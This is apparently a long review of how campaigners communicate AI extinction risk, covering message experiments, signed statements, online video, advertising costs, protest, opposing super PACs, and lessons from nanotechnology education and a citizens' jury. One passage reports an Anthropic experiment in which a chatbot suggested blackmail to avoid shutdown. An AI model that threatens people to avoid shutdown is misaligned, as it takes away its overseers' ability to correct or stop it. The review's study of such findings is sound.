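The entrepreneur concluded that extinction is the wrong message to open with for a mass audience, noting that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march, and the residents were opposing something that would be built near their homes.

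The essay also says, citing Seismic, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, wrote with their colleagues that this concern was holding steady at around 60%. The two figures presumably come from different questions, but a campaigner who saw only one would get the wrong idea about the trend.

People who prefer to lead with extinction have some good replies. The essay accepts that ControlAI used the danger of extinction to win public support from over a hundred parliamentarians, so a message that does badly with the public may do well with lawmakers. MIRI would add that worry about jobs can't produce a worldwide halt. Both rankings also predate the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and a danger that sounded like pure speculation in October 2025 may no longer sound that way.

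### A story that starts with the present

The research firm Engagious found some support for that last point. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with dials, held in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants.

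Engagious recommends a story that begins with problems people already recognise, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moves to an emerging problem, the Hugging Face attack, and to future ones, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or AI becomes a threat on its own. It ends with specific remedies, including government tests, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch".

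The first-round script supported its warning about catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. These were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the quotes with an account of the attack, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified and no longer saw the warnings about future dangers as scaremongering.

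An actual incident may well be more convincing than a worried executive, but these sessions can't prove it, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. To find out which change had worked, Engagious would have needed to assign people at random to scripts that differed in only one respect.

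Trippenbach and colleagues feared that films make the danger look like fiction. Participants in the second round did bring up *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*, but Engagious thought this gave them a familiar reference point. Perhaps a film comparison does harm when listeners have nothing else to go on but helps when they also have a real case to consider, though nobody has tested this.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

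A story that combines near and distant dangers could fail if the distant ones drew attention away from the near ones, as Kayser-Bril complains extinction warnings do. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings have that effect on readers.

The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone. If the four groups were equal, each had about 750 people in the first two experiments and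 1,200 in the third. These are the largest groups in any study of AI messages described here, but they are smaller than the 1,570 people per group needed to detect a five-point gap.

The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as would be expected if existential risk distracted them from those harms. However, the difference was just short of significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the larger third experiment showed a slight change in the opposite direction. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

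The result is encouraging for campaigners who want to mention both extinction and discrimination. In the University of Zurich's *Fear of KI risks*, Gilardi argued that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and says it is untrue that one worry distracts from the other. That is too strong, because the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If a regulator assigns six of its ten inspectors to extinction risk, only four remain for discrimination, however worried the public is about both.

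### Making a distant risk feel close

If people ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives, a campaign could try to supply the missing experience. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that tries to do this. A person answers questions about their life. The system invents how a crisis might begin for them, works out the consequences, and shows them an opening scene. The person then continues the story for six or seven minutes while the AI suggests the next few words.

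The University of Michigan researchers tested the system in two preregistered experiments, neither about AI risk. The first, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and its story concerned a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, some participants used the system to write about the crisis, some read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Each group had about 300 people.

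The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the experts' stories did, and by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but their effects on policy support were very different. For satellites, support was 0.54 standard deviations higher with the personal story than with the expert's, so the average participant in the personal-story group was more supportive than about 70% of those who had read the expert's story. For science funding, the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations, and support was not significantly higher than among people who had written about something unrelated.

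Ashkinaze and colleagues think the reason is that people already had opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. They did not test this directly. If they are right, the method would work better for molecular manufacturing, which few people have any opinion about, than for AI, which is in the news every day.

The method also has drawbacks for outreach. Some participants became so absorbed in their own medical troubles that they stopped thinking about science funding as a policy. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and an extinction story would presumably draw that complaint more often. Ashkinaze and colleagues warned that the system could make an invented danger feel just as personal as a real one.

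Telling people that a danger will arrive soon does not seem to be enough to alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and his colleague Zhang told randomly chosen groups that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the early dates were not significantly more alarmed. McCluskey had hoped that a believable 20-year horizon would get people to pay attention to nanotechnology, but this result suggests that dates may matter less than he thought.

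### Winning support for the wrong policy

A message can do well in a test and still attract supporters who want a different policy from the campaign's. In an invented example, 1,000 people read a leaflet about children and 60 of them write to their legislator, 50 asking for age limits on chatbots and 10 for safety tests on the most powerful systems. Another 1,000 read a leaflet about extinction, and 20 of them write, all asking for safety tests. A researcher who counts letters will prefer the leaflet about children, which produces three times as many, but a campaign that wants safety tests should prefer the leaflet about extinction because it produces twice as many letters asking for them.

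The same thing could happen with the environment, the winning theme in Britain. A company can answer complaints about water and electricity by building its data centre somewhere else or running it on clean power, and still train the same AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign about near harms might lead only to parental controls or a symbolic ban, which could calm the public without making anyone safer. They hope that outrage over something specific, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, will lead to general rules on safety testing, independent audits and legal liability. Such rules could later apply to catastrophic risks as well. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy.

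The entrepreneur's example, Britain's Online Safety Act, shows that a narrow harm can lead to a broad law. The Act grew out of the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material that Instagram showed her, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But chatbots are still far from superintelligence, and the entrepreneur called the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI the least proven part of the argument.

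How much this matters depends on what a campaign wants. In the first round of Engagious' research, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so a group that wants those regulations may not need to mention extinction. But none of the six was a ban on superintelligence, and *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an American poll by the AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred compulsory safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. ControlAI and MIRI therefore can't assume that people who join them out of concern for jobs or children will stay once the safeguards are in place. They could check by asking about the ban itself in their message tests, instead of about "action on AI".

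### After the survey ends

Georgiadis, Wilson, Hou and Ashkinaze all measured people's reactions within minutes. Measuring a lasting change would be much more expensive. If half of a five-point gain wore off in a month, a researcher would need about 6,270 people in each group to detect what was left, which means starting with more than 12,000 in each group if only half answered the second survey. That is a serious expense for a small non-profit, and it may explain why follow-ups are so rare.

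Tests also provide little evidence of what people do in ordinary life. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 to read seven or eight pages, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. A real leaflet has to compete with other mail for attention. Social Change Lab's study came closer to measuring real behaviour, since over a quarter of its participants had signed a real petition by the end. But signing is easiest when the petition appears on screen right after the argument for it.

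Hardly any of the tests included a determined opponent. Engagious played participants a script in favour of rapid AI development, but its arguments were weak, and people didn't believe its promises of miraculous gains in health and food production. The AI industry's supporters can afford more persuasive scripts. One political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, according to the entrepreneur's essay. The AI Policy Institute ran a harder test by presenting most of its policy proposals alongside the strongest objection to each. Support for oversight held up under different wordings, but a one-line objection in a poll is much milder than months of advertising. In Grace and Young's survey, unanswered counterarguments lowered people's estimates of the danger.

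A campaign could test this by showing an opposing advertisement to half the leaflet's readers and half the gardening readers before asking its question. That makes four groups, or about 6,280 people at 1,570 per group. Someone who believes the opposing case should write the advertisement.

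## Choosing channels for a mass audience

A message that tests well still has to reach people. The channel affects how much of the argument they hear, whom they hear it from, and how much it costs to reach each person.

### Books and talks

A book has room for a whole argument, including answers to objections, and it gives journalists a reason to interview the author. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe describes books, briefings and websites as "Rock" resources that support "Wave" responses to the news, such as interviews and social media posts. An interview may last only a few minutes, so a curious listener needs somewhere to find the full argument.

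Reaching a mass audience mainly takes the time of people who can write and speak well. MIRI's communications team had two members at the start of 2024 and soon hired three more. The team made many false starts in explaining technical and upsetting ideas to ordinary readers, and missed its launch dates for a new website. MIRI also had too few good speakers in 2023 to give all the interviews the media wanted, especially with Yudkowsky.

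*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller, but many more people hear about a book than read it, and people who know only this title have learned the book's conclusion without its reasons.

A talk can supply some of the reasons in an hour. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

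Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

This change looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, so the median jumped from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and 6 chose a lower one.

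Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. A talk may therefore work best on people who know little about AI risk, but few such people came, and only one of the 89 had never heard the arguments.

The audience was self-selected, since everyone in the room had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts human extinction. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. About half of the 180 or so attendees are also missing from the results. Forty people answered only the first survey, and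 if some of them left because the talk bored or annoyed them, the remaining answers would make the talk look better than it was.

The survey had no control group either, so part of the rise may have come from people giving the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Anonymous polling makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Soares is the president of MIRI, co-wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write up the survey. Kestin ran the conversation. Both had reasons to hope the evening had worked, but they were open about the self-selection and possible social pressure, and their figures are detailed enough to show how modest the average change was.

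### Signed statements

A signed statement lets organisers quickly show who agrees with them, and it takes little more than a text, a website and good contacts. Four statements about AI differ considerably in what they ask for and who signed them.

| Statement | What it asks for | Who signed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including AI experts and executives | To slow the race between companies |
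| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | That the world treat extinction risk from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | To show that experts take the danger seriously |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | More than 71,000 people, including eight Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon | To show how widespread the opposition is |
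| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A long list of policies, including human control and accountability for AI companies | About 40 organisations, including unions, religious groups and AI campaigners | To build a coalition |

In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) credited the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with starting a global debate, though the executives who signed it did not pause. A specific request is also easy to misunderstand. Nine days after publishing the letter, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it had not asked for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

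The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, avoided this problem by publishing a single sentence that proposed no policy. Company heads could sign it alongside their critics and still go on building more powerful systems, because it committed them to nothing. But pollsters can put the sentence to the public unchanged, which they could not do with a longer text, and this allowed Kestin and Soares to compare their audience with American voters.

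The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* aimed instead to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet until she learns that her colleagues and voters fear it too.

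An unlikely mix of signers helps more than a long list in reaching a mass audience. Bloomberg named two signers in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They also included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The institute's website gives the number of signers as 71,390, which is small compared with a mass audience.

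The organisers seem to have lost some signers by making the stronger request. The Future of Life Institute's list of notable supporters included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none of those companies' chief executives, three of whom had signed the earlier sentence that made no request.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* relies on organisations, which can mobilise their members as well as lend their names. SAG-AFTRA (the American actors' union), the consumer group Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies all endorsed it. But The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the most extreme fears of AI safety advocates. A union may support the whole declaration but use its political influence only to promote the parts about work.

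### Online video

ControlAI's own YouTube channel shows how hard it is to build an audience from nothing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the group's videos there in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with an established creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Established creators already have subscribers and know how to make videos that YouTube will recommend to strangers.

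Other groups have reached the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI (2026) counted 14 videos with creators who together had more than 20 million subscribers, though many people subscribe to several channels and few watch every video.

Nobody can reliably predict a hit. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours made a film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. The staff expected 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million by December. Its next film, about the chatbot Grok, cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views.

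Creators also have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but many people who saw only the title will have missed that it came from an experiment.

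Even an accurate and popular video may lead to very little action. ControlAI worked with the creator Siliconversations on *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a video almost entirely about getting viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A film by the animation channel Rational Animations, also made with ControlAI, had 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails. Viewers are much more likely to act when the whole video is about one easy action than when the description links to it.

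Emails to lawmakers are also a means of winning support. ControlAI reported that more than 30,000 people had sent over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that over 10,000 emails from the group's British subscribers directly won about 5 to 10 parliamentary supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By comparison, about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed in person went on to support its campaign. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that more than 125 British lawmakers support it partly because of messages "from people like you". By that estimate, emails directly account for a small part of this support, though they may also make lawmakers more willing to accept a briefing.

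### What a minute of attention costs

Donors who want to compare channels need a common unit. Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute" per dollar. They multiply a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watch, and then by three weights:

- The audience weight is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world, and higher for people with more influence or talent.
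- The fidelity weight measures how well a minute gets an important message across, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, an early YouTuber on AI safety.
- The alignment weight runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator wants to spread.

Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos cost $1 million over ten years and drew 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 because almost everyone he asked named Miles first and a few said the videos had helped lead them to careers in AI safety. At the other extreme, he gave an overall weight of 0.1 to the short TikTok clips, mostly from interviews, that Michaël Trazzi posted. He also badly underestimated how long people watched these clips, so the calculation below uses Trazzi's corrected figure.

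| | Robert Miles | Trazzi's TikTok clips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000,000 | $26,000 |
| Viewer-minutes | 31,600,000 | 4,150,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 32 | 160 |
| Overall quality weight | 12 | 0.1 |
| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | 379 | 16 |

Although the clips are five times as cost-effective as Miles's videos before the adjustment, Miles's videos are about 24 times as cost-effective as the clips after it. The weights make a minute of Miles's videos worth 120 minutes of the clips, but his videos would still be more cost-effective at any ratio above about five. Trazzi thought his clips deserved a weight of about 1, which would give them a score of 160, compared with 379 for Miles's videos.

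The underlying data are just as uncertain as the weights. Miles told Abramovitch and Austin Chen that he thought he had been given only about $300,000, and estimated that people had watched him for up to 144 million minutes, counting his appearances on the computer science channel Computerphile. Those figures give about 480 minutes per dollar, which would put him ahead of the clips even without weights. But the $300,000 leaves out the value of Miles's unpaid time and what somebody else paid to produce the Computerphile videos. With the original cost of $1 million, he would be slightly behind the clips again, at 144 minutes per dollar.

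A donor's aims should determine the weights. Abramovitch got most of his answers at social gatherings in San Francisco, and acknowledged that this favoured the AI safety community. A weight of 12 may be reasonable for a donor who wants to recruit researchers, but it makes little sense for a campaign to pass a law, because a gifted student's vote counts the same as anyone else's.

Viewer-minutes may also be the wrong measure. Michael Dickens, a commenter, argued that the hundredth minute somebody watches probably matters far less than the first. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, although the hour-long option produces more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video of a minute or less. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per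 dollar, Trazzi's clips came first by a wide margin.

### Paid advertising

Advertising is the most predictable channel, since a campaign can buy a known number of viewers on a chosen date and control every word, but it is expensive. Abramovitch put the price of a 15-second view on YouTube at about three cents, which buys roughly 8 minutes of attention per dollar. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. That is 60 million minutes of attention, or 7.5 minutes per dollar, not counting the cost of making the advertisement.

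At advertising's rate of 8 minutes per dollar, the roughly 11,000 minutes that 180 people spent listening to Soares at Harvard would cost about $1,400. The *AI 2027* film cost about $160,000, including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours. That is about 525 minutes per dollar, far more than advertising. The figure for the Grok film was about 144. Both films were successful, though, and a fair comparison would also include films that hardly anybody watched.

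Sponsoring a creator can also be cheaper than buying advertisements. Spartz estimated, with a wide margin of error, that a sponsor pays $30,000 to $70,000 for a video that gets a million views. At that rate, a collaboration with 1.6 million views would cost $48,000 to $112,000, or three to seven cents per view. That is at most about twice the cost of a view of a 15-second advertisement, and viewers might stay for several minutes. But the comparison holds only if the whole video is about the sponsor's subject, and many sponsors get just a short segment.

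Besides cost, another drawback of advertisements is that viewers haven't chosen to watch them. The AI researcher Neel Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if advertisements reached equally good audiences. A campaign seeking votes may still want to reach people with no interest in AI, but 15 seconds is too short to give them an argument, so MIRI's "do not accept" film sends viewers to a website for the reasons.

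Paid promotion can also make a channel look more popular than it is. Trazzi pointed out that some podcasts on AI safety had bought many of their views. He suggested checking the number of likes, since few people probably chose to watch a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes.

### Messengers and sponsors

Creators bring their audience's trust as well as its attention. Janet Oganah, who posts TikTok videos about AI and work under the name JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her viewers were women, many of them from the African diaspora, who might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. She was one of about a dozen creators on the fellowship that ended in Berkeley. The fellowship required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

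Most of the creators were new to the subject, so they risked getting the technical details wrong. Experts tend to be too technical instead. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research warned the creators that ordinary people don't know terms like "recursive self-improvement". He had practised on strangers in bars and airports, and found that when he simply told them "I think we might all die", they wanted to hear more.

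Campaigners can't assume that a messenger they hire agrees with them. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he took the warnings seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts may make him more believable to sceptical viewers, but those who look up his opinion will find that he isn't convinced by the sponsor's main claim.

Word of mouth costs nothing and reaches people who would never click on a video about AI, but nobody can control what large numbers of volunteers say. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) advises worried people to start by telling their friends, family and colleagues, because people learn which views are reasonable from those they trust. He also suggests explaining how one's own thinking has changed.

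Creators who are paid to promote something should tell their viewers. The US Federal Trade Commission has issued guidelines on disclosing these payments, but many creators ignore them. *Turning Trust to Transactions*, a study of affiliate marketing (commissions on sales made through a creator's links) in 2 million YouTube videos, describes persistent failures to comply. Viewers therefore have some reason to suspect hidden payments.

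Disclosing sponsorship is simple for a single video but harder for a fellowship. If a charity supports a creator for eight weeks and requires a certain number of videos on a subject, but doesn't approve any particular video, the creator could argue that none of them is an advertisement. It is safer to name the charity in every video on the subject, because viewers who discover the connection later may discount everything the creator said about AI, including anything that wasn't sponsored.

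### Protest

Wiblin argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing too fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Protest is suited to that problem because giving up a Saturday to march shows politicians that the issue might also decide a vote, whereas agreeing with a pollster takes only a few seconds. Organisers don't need much money, because the marchers supply most of what a march needs.

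A small protest can do harm. PauseAI's march in London drew 300 people, a record for the group, but a government could take that number as evidence that few people cared. MIRI's pledge, under which people promise to march in Washington only if 100,000 others do, should prevent that. Nobody has to stand in an embarrassingly small crowd, and people who would join only a large one have a reason to sign up early. The disadvantage is that there will be no march if only 90,000 people sign up.

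Protests also depend on other channels for recruits. Spartz said that makers of short videos can seldom get viewers to join an online chat group, "let alone join a protest", but podcasters and makers of longer videos can. A campaign that plans to march should probably spend more of its video budget on longer videos than on short ones.

The worst failure is violence, because opponents will blame the whole movement for one person's crime. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the "incendiary rhetoric" of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone using the suspect's name had written about Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Substack. That doesn't show the book caused the attack, and almost none of its readers have attacked anyone. But a campaign that tells millions of people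 they may soon be killed must expect a few of them to be unstable, so it should reject violence clearly and often.

### Opposing campaigns

AI companies and their allies use many of the same channels, with more money. In August 2025, investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a network to oppose AI regulation. It is built around a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that its backers, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting in more than $100 million. The centre disagrees with the network about regulation, but the technology entrepreneur's essay on LessWrong later gave a similar figure, $125 million.

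At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's video programme would take more than 80 years to spend $100 million. If the super PAC spent all of that on advertisements at 8 minutes of viewing per dollar, it could buy about three minutes for every adult in the United States. It can use the money more efficiently by concentrating on a few close elections. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry.

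Advocates have money too, since wealthy donors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety, and their opponents use this against them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has started his own super PAC and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry also accuse advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Their investments don't make a warning about superintelligence false, but a campaign that takes money from either man should tell its audience about his investment before opponents raise it.

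Some of the opposition may be covert. Wiblin says that someone is funding networks of automated accounts on X to make it seem that most people want to speed up the AI race and oppose regulation. He doesn't know who is paying. He thinks the accounts probably mislead journalists and officials, who spend a lot of time on X. He wants ordinary people to post their real opinions often. But volunteers can't post as much as automated accounts, and a journalist who sees thousands of similar posts may conclude that somebody organised those too. Letters and visits from constituents are much harder to mistake for automated activity.

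## Teaching and public deliberation instead of persuasion

Teachers and organisers of citizens' juries are supposed to let their audience reach its own conclusions, unlike campaigners, who buy advertisements or organise marches to promote a conclusion they have already chosen.

Some socks, for example, contain tiny silver particles that kill germs and stop feet from smelling, but the particles can wash into rivers and may harm fish. A teacher explains how the silver works and what it might do to the fish. A campaigner explains the same things to get the socks banned, and a manufacturer does it to sell them. In a public deliberation, a group of ordinary citizens learns about the socks, questions experts and recommends what the rules should be. The organisers have failed if the group can't follow the arguments or if they steered it towards an answer, but not if it recommends something they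 dislike.

### Whether people need more facts

Many scientists used to believe that people doubted new technologies because they knew too little about them, and that better science education would win them over. Critics call this belief the deficit model. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, wrote that there was little evidence that more education had helped, and that this approach arguably left citizens with nothing to do except approve decisions experts had already made.

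The planners of the American nanotechnology programme feared a revolt like Europe's against genetically modified food, which many of them blamed on exaggerated health fears. In *The larger world of nano*, the historian Cyrus Mody (2008) argued that Europeans objected instead to large corporations taking the benefits while consumers and the environment bore the risks. The mad cow disease scare had also taught them to distrust institutions. Leaflets proving that modified soya was harmless would not have addressed either complaint.

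Mody describes interviews in which Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked nanoscientists about the risks of nanomaterials. Nearly all of them got their information on these risks from news outlets such as CNN, and only one had read any scientific papers on the subject, yet they were certain that the public was being irrational. Mody also cites 2007 surveys in which extra information made mildly optimistic people more optimistic and cautious people more wary.

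Carol Lynn Alpert of Boston's Museum of Science gave the best defence of plain instruction. In *Public Engagement with Nanoscale Science and Engineering*, she agreed that scientists should listen as well as lecture, but pointed out that a real discussion needs a public that understands some science. Only 13% of American adults could correctly explain what a molecule was. A museum that invites such an audience to debate building a transistor atom by atom may lose people who don't know what a transistor is. In *Broadening and Deepening the Impact*, Alpert later suggested that people might need basic understanding before they could deliberate effectively.

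The criticism of the deficit model doesn't refute her argument, because people can need facts to judge a technology even if the facts don't make them like it. But her argument doesn't show that the whole public has to learn the science first, since a jury can teach its own members, as courts do.

### NISE Net

The largest attempt to teach Americans about nanotechnology was the Nanoscale Informal Science Education Network (NISE Net), a government-funded group of science museums that Alpert helped to lead. Since 1997 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research, had required applicants to explain how their work would benefit society. Many researchers met this requirement through outreach, which they had little time for and often did badly. NISE Net paired research centres with museums, whose staff already knew how to talk to the public. It aimed for a dozen close partnerships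 and more than 100 occasional ones.

NISE Network's *Engaging the Public in Nano*, a 2011 guide, sets out four messages:

- Very small things often behave differently from larger ones.
- Scientists have learned to study and make them.
- This work leads to new technologies.
- Those technologies have costs, risks and benefits that nobody can always predict.

The guide relies on familiar examples, such as the gold particles that make medieval stained glass red and the millions of tiny hairs that let geckos stick to walls. During NanoDays, the network's annual festival, museums and research centres ran activities for families and schools. At a museum in Lafayette, Louisiana, more than 300 students helped build a model carbon nanotube three storeys high.

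The guide does not mention molecular manufacturing, proposals for nanofactories, Drexler or grey goo. The closest it comes is a passage on microscopes that can move atoms, which it says allow researchers to "build tiny things one atom at a time".

The omission may be innocent, since a museum that has to explain what an atom is may reasonably leave out a machine that doesn't exist. Alpert also regarded the frightening scenarios of Drexler, Joy and Crichton as a "sideshow", and cited a survey at a Chicago museum in which very few visitors raised fears from science fiction. But Mody (2018), in *Ethics in Nano Education, but First the Ethics of Nano Education*, reports that scientists and officials behind the American programme looked for ways to discredit Drexler's views, including using research on the social effects of nanotechnology to stop his ideas from taking hold with the public. Mody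 knew the programme from the inside, having helped to found one of the research centres it funded. He does not say that anyone told the museums what to leave out.

Educators could have covered the dispute without taking sides. *Nanotechnology and Society* (Miller, Guston and colleagues, 2007), a set of ideas for teachers and museums, used it to show that people choose which technologies to develop. It explained that Drexler and Mihail Roco, an official who helped found the government programme, had promoted very different visions, and that funders had chosen Roco's.

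More broadly, Mody argues that a museum promotes something simply by making an exhibition about it. Visitors to a nanotechnology exhibition learn to admire new inventions, when their country may need repaired bridges more. The guide does discuss risks, including those of silver socks, and says everyone has a role in shaping nanotechnology. But its main example of what an individual can do is decide whether to use a product, which is more a customer's role than a citizen's.

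By 2018 the network, which had dropped "nanoscale" from its name two years earlier, claimed to reach 11 million people a year. That figure doesn't measure what they learned. Before the network existed, evaluators found the style and content of Alpert's nanotechnology shows in Boston "on target". This was useful to the presenters, but a show can suit its audience and still teach them nothing they remember a week later.

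### NanoJury UK

In Britain, the dispute over genetically modified crops led the government to support "upstream" engagement, which means consulting the public early in a technology's development. The best-known experiment was NanoJury UK, held in West Yorkshire in the summer of 2005. Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland, a nanotechnology researcher at Cambridge, had the idea. *The Guardian* was the media partner, and a research centre at Newcastle University ran the sessions.

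*Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), a review of six British projects, describes how the jury worked. The organisers recruited 16 residents (another account says 25) by writing to people on the electoral register and asking youth and community workers for suggestions. The jurors first spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime, a subject they had chosen themselves. They then spent ten sessions of two and a half hours on nanotechnology and heard six witnesses.

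Each witness spoke for up to 15 minutes, left the room while the jurors worked out their questions with a facilitator, and then came back to answer them. openDemocracy quoted one juror, the Halifax taxi driver Mohammed Alyas, as saying that "nano" had meant nothing to the jurors at first, but they "unpacked a lot of it" by questioning witnesses.

NanoJury UK's *Our provisional recommendations* lists 20 proposals and how much support each one had. The jurors fully supported six:

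- A committee that includes members of the public should decide when new research needs a jury.
- The government should be more open about what it spends on nanotechnology.
- It should support the kinds of nanotechnology that bring jobs to Britain.
- Public money should go to long-term problems such as health and the environment.
- Manufacturers should label nanoparticles in plain English, and test them as if they were new substances.
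- Scientists should learn to communicate better.

Most jurors supported four more recommendations, though some were unsure, and only a minority supported another ten. One of these ten called for fewer ethical controls and less red tape, while another would have allowed nanotechnologies only if they made everyone wealthier. By recording these differences, the jurors gave officials a more honest picture than a forced consensus would have.

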